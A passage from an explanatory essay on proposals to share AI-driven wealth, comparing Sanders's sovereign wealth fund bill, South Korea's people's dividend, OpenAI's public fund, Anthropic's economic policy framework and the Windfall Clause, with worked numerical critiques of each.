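Supporters of equal payments can reply that nobody knows exactly whom AI has displaced. A translator whose fees have halved still has a job, and a graduate whom no company hired never appears in a list of layoffs. Thorbecke wants companies that cite software as the reason for layoffs to disclose where and why they make them, so that governments can target help. Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning have outlined a programme for displaced workers that could start at about $700 million a year and grow if job losses rose. Their programme seems a better first step than a dividend while losses are limited. If most workers lost income,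 identifying the victims would matter much less, and equal payments would make more sense.

### Taxes already paid and risks already taken

Companies often reply that they already pay tax and that their shareholders took the risk. This is a serious objection to new levies that take a share of the gains from successful investments but make no allowance for failed ones. It doesn't apply to Kim's clarified proposal, which left tax rates unchanged.

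Suppose investors put $1 billion into each of ten AI companies. Nine fail and the tenth becomes worth $12 billion, so the investors gain $2 billion overall. If the state then takes half of the surviving company, the investors are left with $6 billion, a loss of $4 billion. Investors who expected this would not have funded the ten companies.

A government can avoid the problem by sharing the risk. Emma Casey, Emma Rockall and Helena Roy, writing for the Centre for British Progress, proposed an "AI Bond" that would invest in the British AI industry and spread the returns across the country. The state would pay for its stake and could lose money like any other investor.

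The claim that companies already pay tax is weaker for developers with no taxable profit, though they will owe tax at ordinary rates if they make large profits. Justifying a special levy therefore requires some reason to think ordinary rates will be too low. Anthropic (2026) argues in its Economic Policy Framework that because the United States taxes labour more heavily than capital, a shift of income from wages to profits would mean the government collects a smaller share of the economy in tax.

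Tax revenue also depends on growth. For example, if a country has an income of 100, with 60 going to wages taxed at 30 percent and 40 to profits taxed at 20 percent, the government collects 26. If wages fall to 45 percent of income and profits rise to 55 percent, it collects 24.5. But if income also grows by a third, it collects almost 33. That is more than before, though the government might need still more to support people without work.

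### Investment and workers abroad

The Center Square quoted analysts who expected Sanders's plan to drive AI companies out of the United States, and President Lee had a similar worry about chipmakers. The risk depends on whether the government taxes production or sales. A tax on production gives chipmakers a reason to build elsewhere, but if a country taxes AI services sold to its own residents, a developer gains nothing by moving its offices or data centres. South Korea cannot easily tax memory chips this way because most buyers are abroad.

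Workers may also lose their jobs in countries that have no AI companies to tax. A clerk in Manila could lose a job to an American model running on South Korean memory chips and have no claim under Kim's plan or Sanders's. Anthropic cites an International Labour Organization figure that only 52 percent of the world's people have any social protection.

A national government can fairly reply that it answers to its own citizens and cannot raise taxes for everyone else. The clerk's government could tax AI services itself, but this might not raise much. In a country where people spend an average of $5 a year on these services, a 10 percent tax would bring in 50 cents per person. Only a scheme that moves money across borders would give such a country a substantial share of the gains.

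### The main proposals

| Proposal | Who pays | What triggers payment | Who receives it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim's people's dividend | Nobody pays extra | Excess tax revenue | South Koreans, through programmes still to be chosen | Not adopted |
| Sanders's bill | Shareholders of AI companies and their suppliers | AI sales above $200 million a year | Americans, as Congress decides | In committee |
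| OpenAI's public fund | AI companies, at least in part | Not specified | American citizens | In early talks in July 2026 |
| Anthropic's capital accounts | Government, possibly with shares from AI companies | None, would start now | Americans, with priority for those most exposed to AI | Proposed |
| Anthropic's options for new taxes | AI users, AI companies or owners of capital | Unemployment above past peaks | Possibly everyone, through a basic income | Under study |
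| Windfall Clause | Companies that sign | Profit above 0.1% of world output | People in any country | Apparently unsigned |

### Sanders's plan for public ownership

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would require each qualifying company to issue new shares to a public fund until the fund owned half of the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, which would reduce a 10 percent stake to 5 percent. Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but the company would also owe the fund shares whenever it issued more, including when it paid employees in shares.

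The tax applies once a company's yearly receipts from AI exceed $200 million, whether or not it makes a profit. Consider a start-up worth $2 billion with AI receipts of $199 million, whose founder owns 20 percent, or $400 million. If its receipts rose past $200 million, the tax would cut the founder's stake to $200 million. The company would then have to double in value before the founder recovered the loss, so it would have good reason to turn customers away or split in two.

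The bill would tax OpenAI and its rivals, but it also covers data centres, advanced robots and the chips that go into AI data centres. Its definition would include the American memory maker Micron and, read literally, Samsung and SK hynix, since it covers "any corporation or partnership". However, Sanders's office describes the targets as companies in America, and Congress would struggle to make a South Korean company issue shares. The bill's findings base the tax on the use of people's creative work, but that doesn't justify taking half of a memory maker.

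Companies would also have 90 days to separate their AI business from everything else, which is far too little time. Google, for example, would have to split its models from any business the law didn't count as AI, even where they share staff, data and computers.

The fund could pay out 5 percent of its value each year. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from the senator's office, estimates that this would provide more than $1,000 a year for every American. The headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) mistakenly gives the amount as monthly. The estimate holds only if all the money goes to direct payments. The bill also lets Congress spend it on health care, education and housing, and guarantees nobody a fixed sum.

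It is also unclear where the cash would come from. If the fund's half of the companies is worth $7 trillion, private shareholders own another $7 trillion. To pay the fund a 5 percent annual dividend, the companies would have to pay private shareholders the same, for a total of $700 billion a year. Many AI companies pay little or no dividend. The fund could sell shares instead, but selling 5 percent of its holding every year would reduce its stake from 50 percent to about 30 percent in ten years.

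The press release adds that if the companies lose value, the companies would bear the losses, not the government. That is wrong, because a fund that owns half of the companies would share their losses. A 30 percent fall in share prices would cut the fund from $7 trillion to $4.9 trillion and the payment from about $1,000 to $700.

A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and appoint directors. It would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition and the environment as well as financial solvency, even when this cost the company money. These aims conflict with the dividend, because a commission that delayed a dangerous model would also reduce everyone's payment. The bill addresses part of Kimball's objection by forbidding the fund to rescue failing companies. But Congress could still rescue them with other money, and voters used to a yearly payment might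 demand it.

To stop companies from avoiding the tax by moving their headquarters, the bill would still treat a company that moved as American if the same shareholders owned most of it, or if its managers and much of its business stayed in the United States. These rules would apply to companies that moved only on paper, but they wouldn't stop investors from funding the next developer in another country.

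BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists the bill as in committee since 18 June. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed

OpenAI suggested a Public Wealth Fund in April 2026. According to The Next Web (2026), AI companies would provide part of the money, and the fund would invest in AI and in businesses that adopt it, then pay the returns to American citizens. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". Tech Policy Press criticised the fund as vague and pointed out that OpenAI used the same paper to ask for subsidies for the energy infrastructure that AI needs.

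A more specific version appeared in July, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government 5 percent of its shares. Other leading developers would do the same, and the shares would go into a vehicle resembling Alaska's fund, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Discusses Giving Trump Administration 5% Ownership Stake in Company*. The Next Web valued OpenAI's 5 percent at $42.6 billion, or about $125 per American. A 5 percent yearly payout would give each person roughly $6. If every company in Sanders's $7 trillion estimate gave 5 percent of its shares instead of half, the yearly payout would still be only about $100 per person.

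President Trump has welcomed the general idea and mentioned sending company dividends to Americans. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* reported that Vice President JD Vance prefers "pre-distribution", giving people assets before the gains arrive instead of cash afterwards. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that the talks were at a very early stage and that a deal would probably need an act of Congress.

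Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt or an attempt to win favour with the government. Their suspicion is reasonable, because the White House was then deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models, and a government with shares in OpenAI would gain financially from an early release. But a self-interested offer could still benefit the public, and the better reason to doubt this one is that it would pay so little.

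Anthropic's framework links policies to the unemployment rate. At about 5 percent, it would give more Americans investment accounts, building on existing federal accounts for children, and let AI companies contribute shares. At about 10 percent, it would expand unemployment insurance. Anthropic would consider new taxes on capital gains, consumption or AI use, along with a basic income or a sovereign wealth fund, only if unemployment passed its historical peaks.

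Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts would do little for people who lose their jobs soon. At a return of 5 percent a year, $1,000 grows to about $2,650 in twenty years but only $1,160 in three. The highest trigger is also vague. American unemployment peaked at nearly 15 percent in 2020 and about 25 percent in the 1930s, and the framework doesn't specify which peak applies.

Another weakness of using unemployment as the main trigger is that companies can earn record profits without mass unemployment, as South Korea's chipmakers did in 2026. The same rule would not have prompted South Korea to consider any of the new taxes. However, Anthropic also advises governments to watch wages and labour's share of income, which would have given a warning.

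Sanders's bill overstates Anthropic's position by citing the company as a supporter of an AI sovereign wealth fund. It quotes a 2025 list of ideas that Anthropic said did not necessarily represent its views. In 2026 the company wrote that it was "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for the most severe scenario, but was willing to pay its "fair share". Amodei has gone a little further, writing that taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains could pay for a basic income, Fortune (2026) reported.

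Anthropic and OpenAI have a stake in how governments design such taxes, and the money they have committed so far is for research. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) promises $200 million for outside studies of AI's economic effects and possible responses. OpenAI offered grants of up to $100,000 each, plus credits to use its models. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May that nobody had an answer to how society should share the value AI creates, according to The Asia Business Daily's *In the Age of AI, Who Owns the 'Excess'?*.

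### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. The amount would depend on a company's profit as a share of world output, with higher rates for higher bands, much like income tax. The paper gives the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion.

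| Profit as a share of world output | Rate on profit in this band | Owed, billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 24 |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 464 |
| Above 10% | 50% | 0 |
| Total | | 488 |

The company would give away just under 10 percent of its profit. Because such profits are unlikely, the promise costs little when the company makes it. O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million for a company with a 1 percent chance of earning that much, though their inputs seem to give closer to $1 billion. Companies that are more likely to earn the windfall have less reason to sign, because their expected cost is higher.

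The thresholds are so high that today's record profits barely reach them. World output is about $110 trillion, so payments start at a profit of $110 billion. If Samsung earned 300 trillion won, or roughly $200 billion, it would owe about $900 million, less than half a percent of its profit. That is around 27,000 won per South Korean, or 11 cents for each person in the world. Samsung might owe nothing, because the clause is meant for companies that profit from their own AI breakthroughs.

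Critics ask why governments shouldn't tax the windfall instead. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but argue that persuading a few companies is easier than winning a political majority. A voluntary pledge can also send money to other countries, which few national taxes do. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that companies would find loopholes, and suggest careful contracts and monitoring as a partial remedy. Companies can also refuse to sign, which a voluntary scheme can't prevent.

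Jason Valenti, a product manager, posted a revised version on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026 and wrote that the original had "mostly sat on the shelf". No leading developer appears to have signed the original. In Valenti's version, payments would start when profits reached 0.25 percent of world output, about $275 billion, and the rate would rise to 25 percent on profits above 1 percent of world output. Valenti would also start a fund now by charging large AI data centres a few dollars per megawatt-hour of electricity. Valenti estimates that during its first decade the fee would raise a few billion dollars and nobody would receive a dividend.
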